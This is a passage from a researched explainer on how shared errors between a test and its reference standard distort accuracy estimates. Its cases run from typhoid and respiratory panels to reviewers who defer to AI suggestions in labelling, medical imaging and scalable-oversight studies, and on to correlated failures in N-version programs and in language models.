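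If a manufacturer has no reference standard, the FDA recommends publishing the original table and renaming the statistics. The share of the established test's positives that the new test also finds positive becomes "positive percent agreement", which is 90.9% here. The corresponding figure for negatives is 97.2%. These figures still don't carry over to other groups of patients. If there were four times as many people without the condition and both tests performed exactly as before, positive percent agreement would fall to 76.8%, because the established test would produce more false positives and the new test would correctly give negative results for most of them.

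### A typhoid test that looks better than it is

Shared errors can also inflate a test's apparent accuracy without any retesting, as in Foody's simulations. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) includes a hypothetical example based on blood culture, the usual standard of comparison for typhoid. In the example, culture detects half of all infections and gives no false positives, and a new test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

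Every culture-positive patient is infected, so comparing the new test with culture gives the new test's correct sensitivity, 80%, if the two tests miss patients independently. But if their results correlate at 0.4 among infected patients, the new test's sensitivity appears to be 96%.

Among 1,000 infected patients, culture detects 500. The new test detects 800 in both cases, but not the same 800:

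| | Detected among the 500 that culture finds | Detected among the 500 that culture misses | Missed by both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 480 | 320 | 180 |

Comparing the new test with culture measures sensitivity from the first column alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the highest that these detection rates allow, the new test would find all 500 patients in that column and appear perfect, while missing 200 other infected patients.

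Storey and colleagues do not know how large the correlation is for real typhoid tests, but they think a new test would probably be correlated with the existing ones, because the tests may depend on related biological signals. Their review also pooled 16 real comparisons of blood culture with PCR, a method of detecting the bacterium's DNA, and estimated PCR's sensitivity at 96%. This figure could come from a PCR test that detects 96% of infections, or from a weaker one that tends to miss the same patients as culture.

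Storey and colleagues recommend a composite reference standard, which combines several tests by a fixed rule. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that leaving the new test out of the composite prevents its result from influencing the standard it is judged against. The composite can still be inaccurate. In the typhoid example, it counts a patient as infected if they have a fever and are positive on either blood culture or a second test that is 85% sensitive and 85% specific. If the new test's correlation with culture is still 0.4, its sensitivity appears to be only 53.2% when judged against this composite.

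This happens because the composite has many false positives. If 200 of 1,000 patients have typhoid, it flags 148 of them, along with 96 patients who don't have it. The new test is correctly negative for most of those 96, and each correct negative is counted as a miss. The estimates were closest to the truth when the new test's results had a correlation of 0.7 with the second test's. Sensitivity was then estimated at 75.4% and specificity at 92.6%. Shared errors made the new test look better, the composite's own errors made it look worse, and the two effects happened to nearly cancel out.

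### Two respiratory panels in 2026

Laboratories still retest only the disputed samples, though they use the results differently. Pryce, Haygarth and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, compared two tests that each detect several respiratory viruses in one swab. They took 2,000 swabs that their hospital network in Western Australia had already tested with BioFire, an established panel, and retested them with a newer one, RespiV. When the two tests gave different results for influenza A, influenza B, respiratory syncytial virus or the virus that causes COVID-19, the team ran a third test, Xpert, and took the majority result as the consensus.

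The two panels disagreed on 64 of the 8,000 results for these viruses. Under the consensus, 34 of these were RespiV's errors and 30 were BioFire's. The other 7,936 results, on which the panels agreed, went into the consensus unchecked. Across the four viruses, RespiV detected 92.0% of BioFire's positives and 97.7% of the consensus positives. Checking only the disagreements could not have lowered either panel's measured agreement. Pryce and colleagues nevertheless list the third test among the study's strengths, and say that earlier studies without one could not accurately assess true positives and true negatives.

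Pryce and colleagues' own follow-up casts doubt on some of the consensus results. RespiV had detected influenza A on 14 swabs, but BioFire and Xpert had not, so the consensus was negative. The researchers then sequenced the genetic material that RespiV had amplified from those swabs, and all 14 sequences came from influenza A. They could not rule out contamination, and a repeat RespiV test was positive for only one of the swabs. But they found five distinct sequences, which fits better with small amounts of virus from the patients. If that is right, BioFire and Xpert missed the same low-level infections, so the consensus was wrong about those swabs. Xpert was also at a disadvantage because it was run on swabs that had spent months in a freezer.

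Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, also retested disagreements but left their main results unchanged. They compared LabTurbo's new 22-target panel with BioFire on 1,482 fresh or recently frozen swabs and 240 archived ones. A third panel agreed with LabTurbo on 55 of the 86 disagreements and with BioFire on 31. They didn't reclassify any results because they reasoned that the third panel was also imperfect, that the samples had aged before the retest, and that nobody had used the third panel on the samples where the first two agreed.

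The decision noticeably affected the result for rhinovirus and enterovirus, which the panel reports as one target. LabTurbo detected 172 of BioFire's 188 positives in the main set of swabs, or 91.5%. The third panel found the virus in only three of the 16 swabs that LabTurbo had missed by BioFire's standard, and in two of the five that were positive only on LabTurbo. Using the third panel's results to settle these disagreements would have raised the figure to 98.3% (174 of 177). LabTurbo funded the study and wrote its protocol, so the decision lowered the reported figure for the sponsor's own test.

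### When the reference reads the same image

Swab tests examine a sample by different chemical means, but many studies of medical AI compare a model's reading of an image with an expert's reading of the same image. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI systems that detect apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the reference was a human reading of the image the model had received. Only eight used a reference independent of the image, and two of those used the outcome of treatment years later, which is weak evidence of whether a lesion was there at the time. Alkhattab and Bokhary did not choose the 44 studies as a representative sample, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

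Ordinary dental X-rays miss most of this disease. In a study of jaws from human cadavers, where researchers could check the tissue under a microscope, readers detected 27% of the diseased roots from a single digital X-ray and 89% from cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan. In simulations, lesions confined to the spongy inner bone were invisible on X-rays below 1 mm at the incisors and below 3 mm at the molars. People and programs that work from the X-ray alone will therefore all miss these small lesions.

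An expert who has never seen the model's output will still miss those lesions, because the X-ray does not record them. Blinding the expert prevents incorporation bias, in which the result of the test under evaluation becomes part of the reference, as it would if the expert saw the model's markings and adopted them. Alkhattab and Bokhary found no study in their set that described the expert using the model's output to make the label. The main problem was that the model and the expert relied on the same incomplete evidence.

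A reference's independence and its accuracy are separate properties. A blinded reading of a CT scan is independent of the X-ray, but still misses about one diseased root in ten. A panel of experts might record everything visible on an X-ray, yet their labels would depend entirely on the same image the model used. Such labels are a suitable reference for a model meant only to find dark areas on X-rays, but they become misleading when a study presents agreement with them as detection of disease.

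Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate what a reported sensitivity of 90% would mean for a model that simply imitates its human labels. Among 100 diseased roots, an expert reading the X-ray finds 27, and the model finds about 24 of those. It also flags about 2% of the 73 that the expert missed, its usual rate of false alarms, which adds one or two. Its sensitivity to the disease is therefore about 26%. They present this as a scenario, not a correction for published results, because a real model might pick up signs that experts overlook, or might share their blind spots even more closely. Researchers cannot determine which is true from the experts' labels alone.

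One commercial family of AI systems has been tested against both kinds of reference. Its sensitivity was 92.3% when the reference was an expert and a trainee who read the same 20 X-rays. In a study of 339 teeth, where the reference was CT scans that two specialists read blind, its sensitivity was 47.9%, compared with 65.3% for clinicians. The two studies also differed in their patients, size and design, so the choice of reference may explain only part of the gap.

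## Experiments in which reviewers see a model's answer

The dental experts had apparently not seen the model's output, but labelling projects often show reviewers a model's labels, because correcting a draft seems quicker than labelling from scratch. In this practice, called pre-annotation, a model fills in the labels and a person changes the ones that look wrong. Developers may then use the corrected labels to score the same model.

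A reviewer who leaves a model's wrong label in place might have chosen the right one if she hadn't seen the model's answer, or she might have made the same mistake anyway. Both cases produce a shared error, but hiding the model's label prevents it only in the first. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to know how the same people, or similar people, answer without seeing the model's label, and not every experiment includes that comparison.

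### Scores that rise although the model stays the same

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 crowd workers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the work concerned 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. The workers could give each excerpt any of 20 labels, such as the vaccination motives "family and friends" and "not wanting to get the virus". A label counted if at least three of five workers chose it.

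A control group saw only the excerpts. Three groups also saw labels proposed by GPT-4, a commercial language model. One group read them in a line headed "Suggested tags", another read the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw the suggested options already highlighted on the form. The team repeated the plain-text version with a second model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

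The control group's majority labels included 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels, compared with between 81% and 87% in the groups that saw the proposals. The figure stayed far above 40% even when workers were told that the suggestions came from an AI. All five workers endorsed 8% of GPT-4's labels in the control group and 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. A project that reports agreement among its annotators as evidence of quality would therefore have looked more reliable if it had shown them the suggestions.

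Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models with F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of the model's labels that match the reference) with recall (the share of the reference labels that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model gives a label to 30 excerpts. A crowd that doesn't see the model's suggestions gives the same label to 10 excerpts, 8 of which are among the model's 30. Scored against this crowd, the model has 27% precision, 80% recall and an F1 of 0.40. A second crowd sees the model's suggestions, accepts 24 of them and adds two excerpts of its own. Scored against the second crowd, the same 30 labels have 80% precision, 92% recall and an F1 of 0.86.

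In the experiment, too, each model scored higher against a crowd that had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 labels was 0.47 against the unaided crowd and 0.79 against the crowd that had read its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison, with its own suggestions shown. GPT-4's largest gain, from 0.20 to 0.76, was on a label for health education by community organisations.

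These experiments deliberately produce the failure of the disagreement-based audit. In the earlier formula for two possible labels, d = c + r − 2s, r and s rise by the same amount each time a reviewer replaces a correct reference label with the model's wrong one. The disagreement rate d therefore falls while the model's own error rate c stays the same, so the improvement the auditor sees comes entirely from new errors in the reference.

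The task is subjective and has no ground truth, so we don't know how many of the adopted labels were wrong. A worker choosing among 20 labels may overlook one that fits, and a suggestion could remind her of it. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that human annotators may be noisier than the model on such tasks. The experiment therefore shows that reference labels shift toward the suggestions, but not that they get worse.

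Even so, an analyst could draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels. The unaided crowd found people "basing decisions on data" in only 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive for vaccination. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19, which tied it for second place. Inattention probably doesn't explain the difference, because workers with suggestions failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group. They also took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions against 54 without, although they spent some of that time on an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

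### Which wrong suggestions survive review

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a value "according to the AI" for one year and one scope (a category of emissions, such as those from purchased electricity). The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Experts had already established the correct values, so the researchers could count the wrong suggestions that reviewers missed.

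Each worker saw ten tables, and the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven came with a wrong value. Beck and colleagues call it undercorrection when a reviewer accepts a wrong suggestion. How often it happened depended on the type of error:

| What was wrong with the suggested value | Reviewers who caught it | Reviewers who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelt number, such as confused digits | 82% | 18% |
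| A number from the wrong year or scope | about 77% | about 23% |
| A number that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% | 69% |

If the four wrong tables contained one misspelling, one wrong year, one wrong scope and one broken definition, reviewers accepted about a third of the wrong values overall.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes the suggestions caused. Many seem to have had another source. In one table, the suggested value was correct, but recognising this required knowing two methods of accounting for electricity emissions, and only 21% of reviewers judged it correct. Most reviewers wrongly rejected the suggestion, so they cannot have been deferring to it. The same lack of knowledge may explain much of the 69% in the last row.

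About 1,200 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. The more sceptical half caught more of the wrong values and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct values. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This doesn't show that scepticism caused the difference, because people can't be assigned to be sceptical and sceptics may differ in other ways. Beck and colleagues note that the result is awkward for AI researchers who check their own systems' output, because they probably like AI more than most people do.

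The changes to the task had little effect. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Some workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, as people tend to when rejecting takes more work, but they also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy did not suffer.

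### Questions the reviewer cannot answer alone

Researchers on scalable oversight study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. An influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues seemed encouraging because people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* to find out why they did better.

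On a set of factual exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer if they didn't. In the original experiment's second task, participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read, so they had little knowledge of their own to use. The number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy on that task.

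Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations as well as more mistakes, so the message counts do not prove that people used this strategy. But the strategy would be enough to produce a gain. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 47.5%. A model is right on 70% of the questions she knows and 70% of those she doesn't. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the model's answers to the rest, the pair scores 30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%, or 79%.

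The pair is more accurate than either member alone, but the person has corrected the model only where she already knew the answer, never by finding a flaw in its reasoning. The remaining 21% of questions are all shared errors, so comparing her final answers with the model's would show no disagreement on them. If the model were right 95% of the time, the pair would score 96.5%, and all its errors would still be shared.

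Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the preliminary one, 192 online participants each answered four difficult questions, with two options per question, after talking with GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying it. A group that also read the model's arguments for both options was right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy.

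The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a probability for each of the two options. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always correct, and revised their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave their final probabilities. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

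GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions. Participants were right on 74% of questions without the research suggestions and 73% with them. They would have scored about the same by always agreeing with the model. Reading a wrong answer made them more confident in it, and so did the research meant to test it. The research had some value, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But when several participants found no contradictory evidence, they treated that as confirmation. One who had accepted a wrong answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

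Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But a question that misleads GPT-4 may also mislead a lay person with a search engine, so some participants might have reached the wrong answer even without seeing the model's. The experiment cannot rule this out, because both groups saw GPT-4's answer and nobody researched the same questions without it.

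### Radiologists and pathologists given wrong advice

These reviewers all lacked specialist knowledge, whereas reference labellers are usually experts. Dratsch and colleagues found the largest effect on experts, in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, calls the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion while looking at ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten of the supposed AI ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

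| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Both columns cover mammograms shown with a suggestion, so the gap between them combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The gap also reflects how the radiologists responded to an invented system that had just been right ten times in a row.

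Seeing advice may affect reviewers more than being told that it came from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was presented as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly, whichever source it was attributed to. An auditor who shows crowd workers' labels to an expert therefore runs a similar risk to one who shows a model's labels.

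In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a real model. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the model's estimate on screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In about 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been correct alone gave an incorrect estimate after seeing an incorrect one from the model.

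An expert can end up with the model's wrong label without fully accepting its estimate. Rosbach and colleagues found that the model's estimate influenced the expert's final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. Suppose 20% of the cells are tumour cells. The expert first estimates 20%, but the model estimates 40%. If she settles on 30%, she crosses the threshold between the two labels, and her label now matches the model's wrong one.

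Overall, the experts still did better with the model than without it. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Experts with more years of practice, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the model less. Nobody made a second estimate without the model, so some of the 7% may be ordinary variation between two attempts at a difficult visual judgement.

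*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger randomised trial that comes closer to separating the two causes of a match. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases twice, four weeks apart, once with an AI model's prediction and once without. With the model, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and agreement among the pathologists, measured by kappa, rose from 0.55 to 0.76. Of the 5,264 pairs of readings, 477 had a diagnosis that was wrong without the model and right with it, and 32 had the reverse.

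 The model was wrong on only 15 cases, which gives 120 assisted readings with a wrong prediction on screen:

| Final diagnosis when the model was wrong | Readings |
|---|---|
| Correct | 26 |
| Same as the model's, after a correct diagnosis without it | 12 |
| Same as the model's, after a wrong diagnosis without it | 81 |
| Wrong in some other way | 1 |

An auditor who used the assisted diagnoses as the reference would have passed 93 of the model's 120 wrong predictions. Hiding the predictions from the pathologists would have exposed roughly 12 of those. In the other 81, the pathologist was also wrong without the model. Where only two diagnoses were possible, the pathologist's wrong diagnosis must match the model's, so hiding the prediction would have changed nothing. One of the four tasks was to name the organ where a tumour had started, and some of the unaided mistakes in that task may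 have differed from the model's and shown up as disagreements.

Guo and colleagues report the 12 harmful changes as 0.2% of all assisted readings. This figure is low mainly because the model was rarely wrong, whereas the model in the tumour-cell experiment made substantial errors on about half of the images. The lung model was wrong in 120 readings, and the pathologists had been right without it in at most 39 of them. The 12 harmful changes were therefore at least 31% of the correct diagnoses that a wrong prediction could have overturned. That estimate is based on 15 cases and includes some ordinary changes of mind, since pathologists went from right to wrong in 20 other readings without adopting a wrong prediction.

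Like lay people, experts abandon correct answers for wrong suggestions, but experience reduces the effect in most of these studies, so the size of the effect in lay people does not carry over to experts. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Deferring when one doesn't know should matter less for experts, who know more, but they too have cases they cannot settle alone. Sceptical crowd workers caught more errors, but whether sceptical experts do too remains open. Beck and colleagues raise that question about radiologists but do not test it.

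### When the answer key is disputed

Researchers need reference labels to count a model's wrong suggestions. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested how much the choice of reference matters. They had 51 Hungarian secondary-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with a model's help and once without, 28 days apart and in random order. The X-rays came from a public repository, and the model had learned from that repository's labels. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the model matched the repository's labels on exactly 35 of the 50.

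A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the same X-rays without seeing the repository's labels, the model's predictions or the students' answers. They put 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. The main comparison with the panel left those images out:

| Reference | Images | Accuracy without the model | Accuracy with the model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
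| Repository labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| Panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

The model clearly helped, as measured by the repository's labels. The gain was half as large when measured by the panel's labels and was not statistically significant in the main analysis, although two secondary tests detected a small benefit.

Baltay and colleagues rejected shared error as an explanation for their set of images. A model trained on the repository's labels could have learned their mistakes, and students who copied those mistakes would have gained credit for them. If so, the model should have agreed with the repository especially often on the 28 X-rays where the panel did not. It agreed on 61% of those, compared with 82% of the rest. However, the researchers had fixed the model's mix of errors by their choice of images, so the result is weak evidence of how such models behave in general.

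The researchers instead attribute the difference to disputed reference labels. Most of the gain came from the 23 doubtful X-rays, on which the model's prediction moved students towards the repository's label 116 times and away from it 26 times. When they kept all 50 images and counted the doubtful ones as either all healthy or all diseased, the benefit was not significant in either case.

The panel is not a reliable standard either. Its members agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.18 on the full five-grade scale, and 0.38 when they only had to separate healthy from diseased. They also gave higher grades on average than the repository, which could mean that they were stricter rather than more accurate. Baltay and colleagues do not claim that the panel is closer to the truth. The new labels did not cause most of the change, since there was no significant gain on the 27 clear images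 even with the repository's own labels.

Shared errors may still account for a few of the students' answers. On two X-rays, the repository and the model both indicated a healthy knee, but the panel saw disease. Students agreed with the model 51 times on these two, and the repository's labels counted all of those answers as correct. On three other X-rays, the model and the panel saw disease where the repository had recorded none. Students agreed with the model 101 times on these three, and by the repository's labels they appeared to have trusted it too much. If the panel was right about all five knees, scoring against the repository's labels missed some misplaced trust in the model and counted some justified trust as a mistake.

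### Answering before seeing the suggestion

One proposed remedy is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's. In the knee experiment's session with the model, students marked what they saw, gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence before they saw the prediction. Their first diagnoses were 60.4% accurate by the repository's labels, the same as in the session without the model.

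Many then changed their minds. By the repository's labels, students corrected 184 wrong answers after seeing the prediction and abandoned 59 right ones. By the panel's labels for the 27 clear images, they corrected 61 and abandoned 40. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, also compares answers before and after the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among that study's students, it fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. The freelancers who researched law and surgery had also stated a probability first, but still grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

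So answering first does not stop people from adopting a wrong suggestion. It may still make them less likely to do so, but testing this requires a comparison group that sees the suggestion straight away, and neither Baltay and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues included one. Warnings might also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment in which 175 university students classified fictitious tissue samples, reports that warnings make people take on less of an AI's bias. The people who reviewed GPT-4's answers had received a mild warning of this kind, and they were about as accurate as if they had always agreed with GPT-4.

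Recording the reviewer's first answer helps an auditor more than relying on the reviewer to stick to it. Suppose the bookkeeper has to type a category before the software's suggestion appears. She types "travel" for the taxi fare, sees "meals", and changes her answer to match. An auditor who compares the software's answer with her first one will still count a disagreement and look at the receipt. In the knee experiment, the first answers were as accurate as those from a session without the model, so the model's earlier predictions do not seem to have affected them.

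Reviewers who answer before seeing the model's answer have to label every item in the audit from scratch, so they lose the time that pre-annotation was supposed to save. Guo and colleagues measured a saving of 18% in the median time for a diagnosis, whereas the crowd workers in New York's vaccination study saved no time. A reviewer's first answer also reveals a shared error only when it differs from the model's. In most of the readings where the lung pathologists matched a wrong prediction, they had already been wrong without it.

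## Shared errors among labellers who work separately

Even when neither labeller sees the other's answers, shared training or misleading items can lead both to make the same mistake. Measuring how often this happens requires items with known answers and labellers who worked separately. Software engineers ran an early experiment of this kind in the 1980s, using computer programs as the labellers.

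### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Suppose three teams each write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all three on every input and uses the answer that at least two of them give. Engineers call this N-version programming. They hoped it would make safety-critical software more reliable, since separate teams should make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that evaluates 241 yes-or-no conditions for a missile-launch decision. Each version had to pass tests on 200 typical inputs before the researchers ran it on a million more. On average, the versions failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, and six never failed. But several versions failed on the same input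 far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives failure rates of 0.0698% of inputs for a single program and 0.0037% for a majority vote of three, so voting cut failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, at least two of the three would have failed on no more than about 0.00015% of inputs, and voting would have cut failures by a factor of nearly 480. The majority was therefore wrong at least 25 times as often as independence predicts.

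Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They called the programs casual classroom work, too small and too little tested, and said that their own more disciplined project had found hardly any identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they found no evidence that anyone had tested that project's programs for independence. The UCLA researchers had counted identical faults in the code, but two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in different parts of the code.

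The student programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, so poor workmanship doesn't explain the result well, although some of the UCLA experiments may have used unusually difficult inputs. Contact between the programmers doesn't explain it either, because some of them worked 3,000 miles apart and all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. More testing might not have helped. In a later study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write programs, and an auditor of labels has the same problem.

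One critic, Mark Joseph, objected that the experiment counted a failure whenever a majority of programs failed, although a vote returns a wrong answer only if the wrong outputs match. This distinction matters for labels too. The vote among Knight and Leveson's programs was therefore repeated separately on each of the 241 conditions, and the results were identical. Each condition has only two possible answers, so programs that were wrong on the same condition gave the same wrong answer.

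The strongest support came from a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to the critics' own. A team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, analysed them and reached the same conclusion. The critics could still be right that a stricter method would reduce joint failures, but at the time they had no controlled experiment to show it. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

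### Why separate labellers fail on the same items

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a model of joint failure that needs no contact between the programmers. It carries over directly to labels. Let θ be the chance that a labeller drawn at random from some population gets a particular item wrong. On that item, two labellers err independently, so the chance that both are wrong is θ². The average of θ² over all items gives the rate at which both are wrong:

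E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what an auditor would predict by multiplying the two overall error rates. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much the items differ in difficulty. Unless every item is equally hard, this variance is positive and the two labellers fail together more often than the first term alone implies.

For example, take 10,000 comments with two possible labels, of which each labeller gets 680 wrong. In the first row below, every comment has a 6.8% chance of an error. In the second, 1,000 hard comments have a 50% chance and the other 9,000 have a 2% chance. In the third, 500 misleading comments have a 98% chance and the other 9,500 have a 2% chance.

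| Comments | Both labellers wrong | Disagreements | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 46 | 1,268 | 0 |
| 1,000 hard | 254 | 853 | 0.33 |
| 500 misleading | 484 | 392 | 0.69 |

The true error rate is 6.8% in every case, but an audit would give an estimate of 12.7%, 8.5% or 3.9%. Misleading comments make the audit too optimistic, while hard comments produce many shared errors without doing so, because two labellers who are both guessing disagree as often as they agree. Adding labellers also helps far more with hard comments. Nine labellers would all be wrong on about 2 of the 1,000 hard comments, but on about 417 of the 500 misleading ones.

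The value of θ depends on the labellers as well as the item. A question about a historical date misleads pupils whose textbook misprints the date but is easy for everyone else. The model therefore covers both errors caused by shared training and errors caused by items that would mislead anyone, but an auditor can't use it to tell them apart.

A cheap labeller and a reference labeller usually come from different populations, so each item has two values of θ, one for each population. The rate at which both labellers are wrong is c × r, the product of their error rates, plus the covariance of the two values. The covariance is positive if items that are hard for one population tend to be hard for the other. It can also be zero, or negative if experts err mostly on items that are easy for the cheap labeller. Evidence that language models share errors with one another therefore does not show how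 many errors they share with experts.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Language models have made it cheap to produce extra versions of a program and extra labels. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with extra program versions again, and many researchers have now measured how much the errors in models' labels overlap.

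Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, evaluated more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match 33% of the time. In the earlier notation for more than two labels, the 60% is s / (s + u), the fraction of joint errors that a disagreement-based audit would miss.

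*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) examined three models' answers to 1,500 four-option questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. Some of this matching could come from habit, since two models that both favour option C will often match even if no question misleads them. The researchers therefore shuffled answers between questions, which keeps each model's habits but breaks the link to the question. This gives a better baseline than random choice. The figure fell to 26–27%, so most of the matching depends on the particular question.

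How often models choose the same wrong answer varies with the subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models answered more than 12,000 questions with ten options each, and there were 160 questions that every model got wrong. On those 160, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged fairly evenly from 23%, about what chance would give, to 100%.

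On some tasks, labellers share few errors. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), three Llama models multiplied five-digit numbers. Of the problems that at least one model got wrong, all three missed only 0.7%. The figure was 6.9% for graduate science questions and 35.7% for competition mathematics, although the last is based on 14 problems.

### Whether different families help

AUDIOPROCESSBENCH uses two labelling models from different families to avoid shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, found that models with the same developer or architecture do have more similar errors, but that models from different companies don't always err independently. In one comparison, a model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no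 publicly stated relationship between the two. Misleading questions alone seem unlikely to explain such close agreement, since other pairs matched much less often.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found that error correlation averaged 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families. A second model is therefore more useful than a second answer from the first, but changing the family adds little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no distinguishable difference between same-family and different-family pairs among 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. A bigger change in design may help more. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), RoBERTa, an older kind of language model, shared fewer errors with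 the newer models. Of the documents that at least one model in a pair got wrong, both got wrong a fraction of 0.24 on one task and 0.27 on another. This overlap is probably still above chance, since unrelated errors would have produced about 0.13 on one of the datasets.

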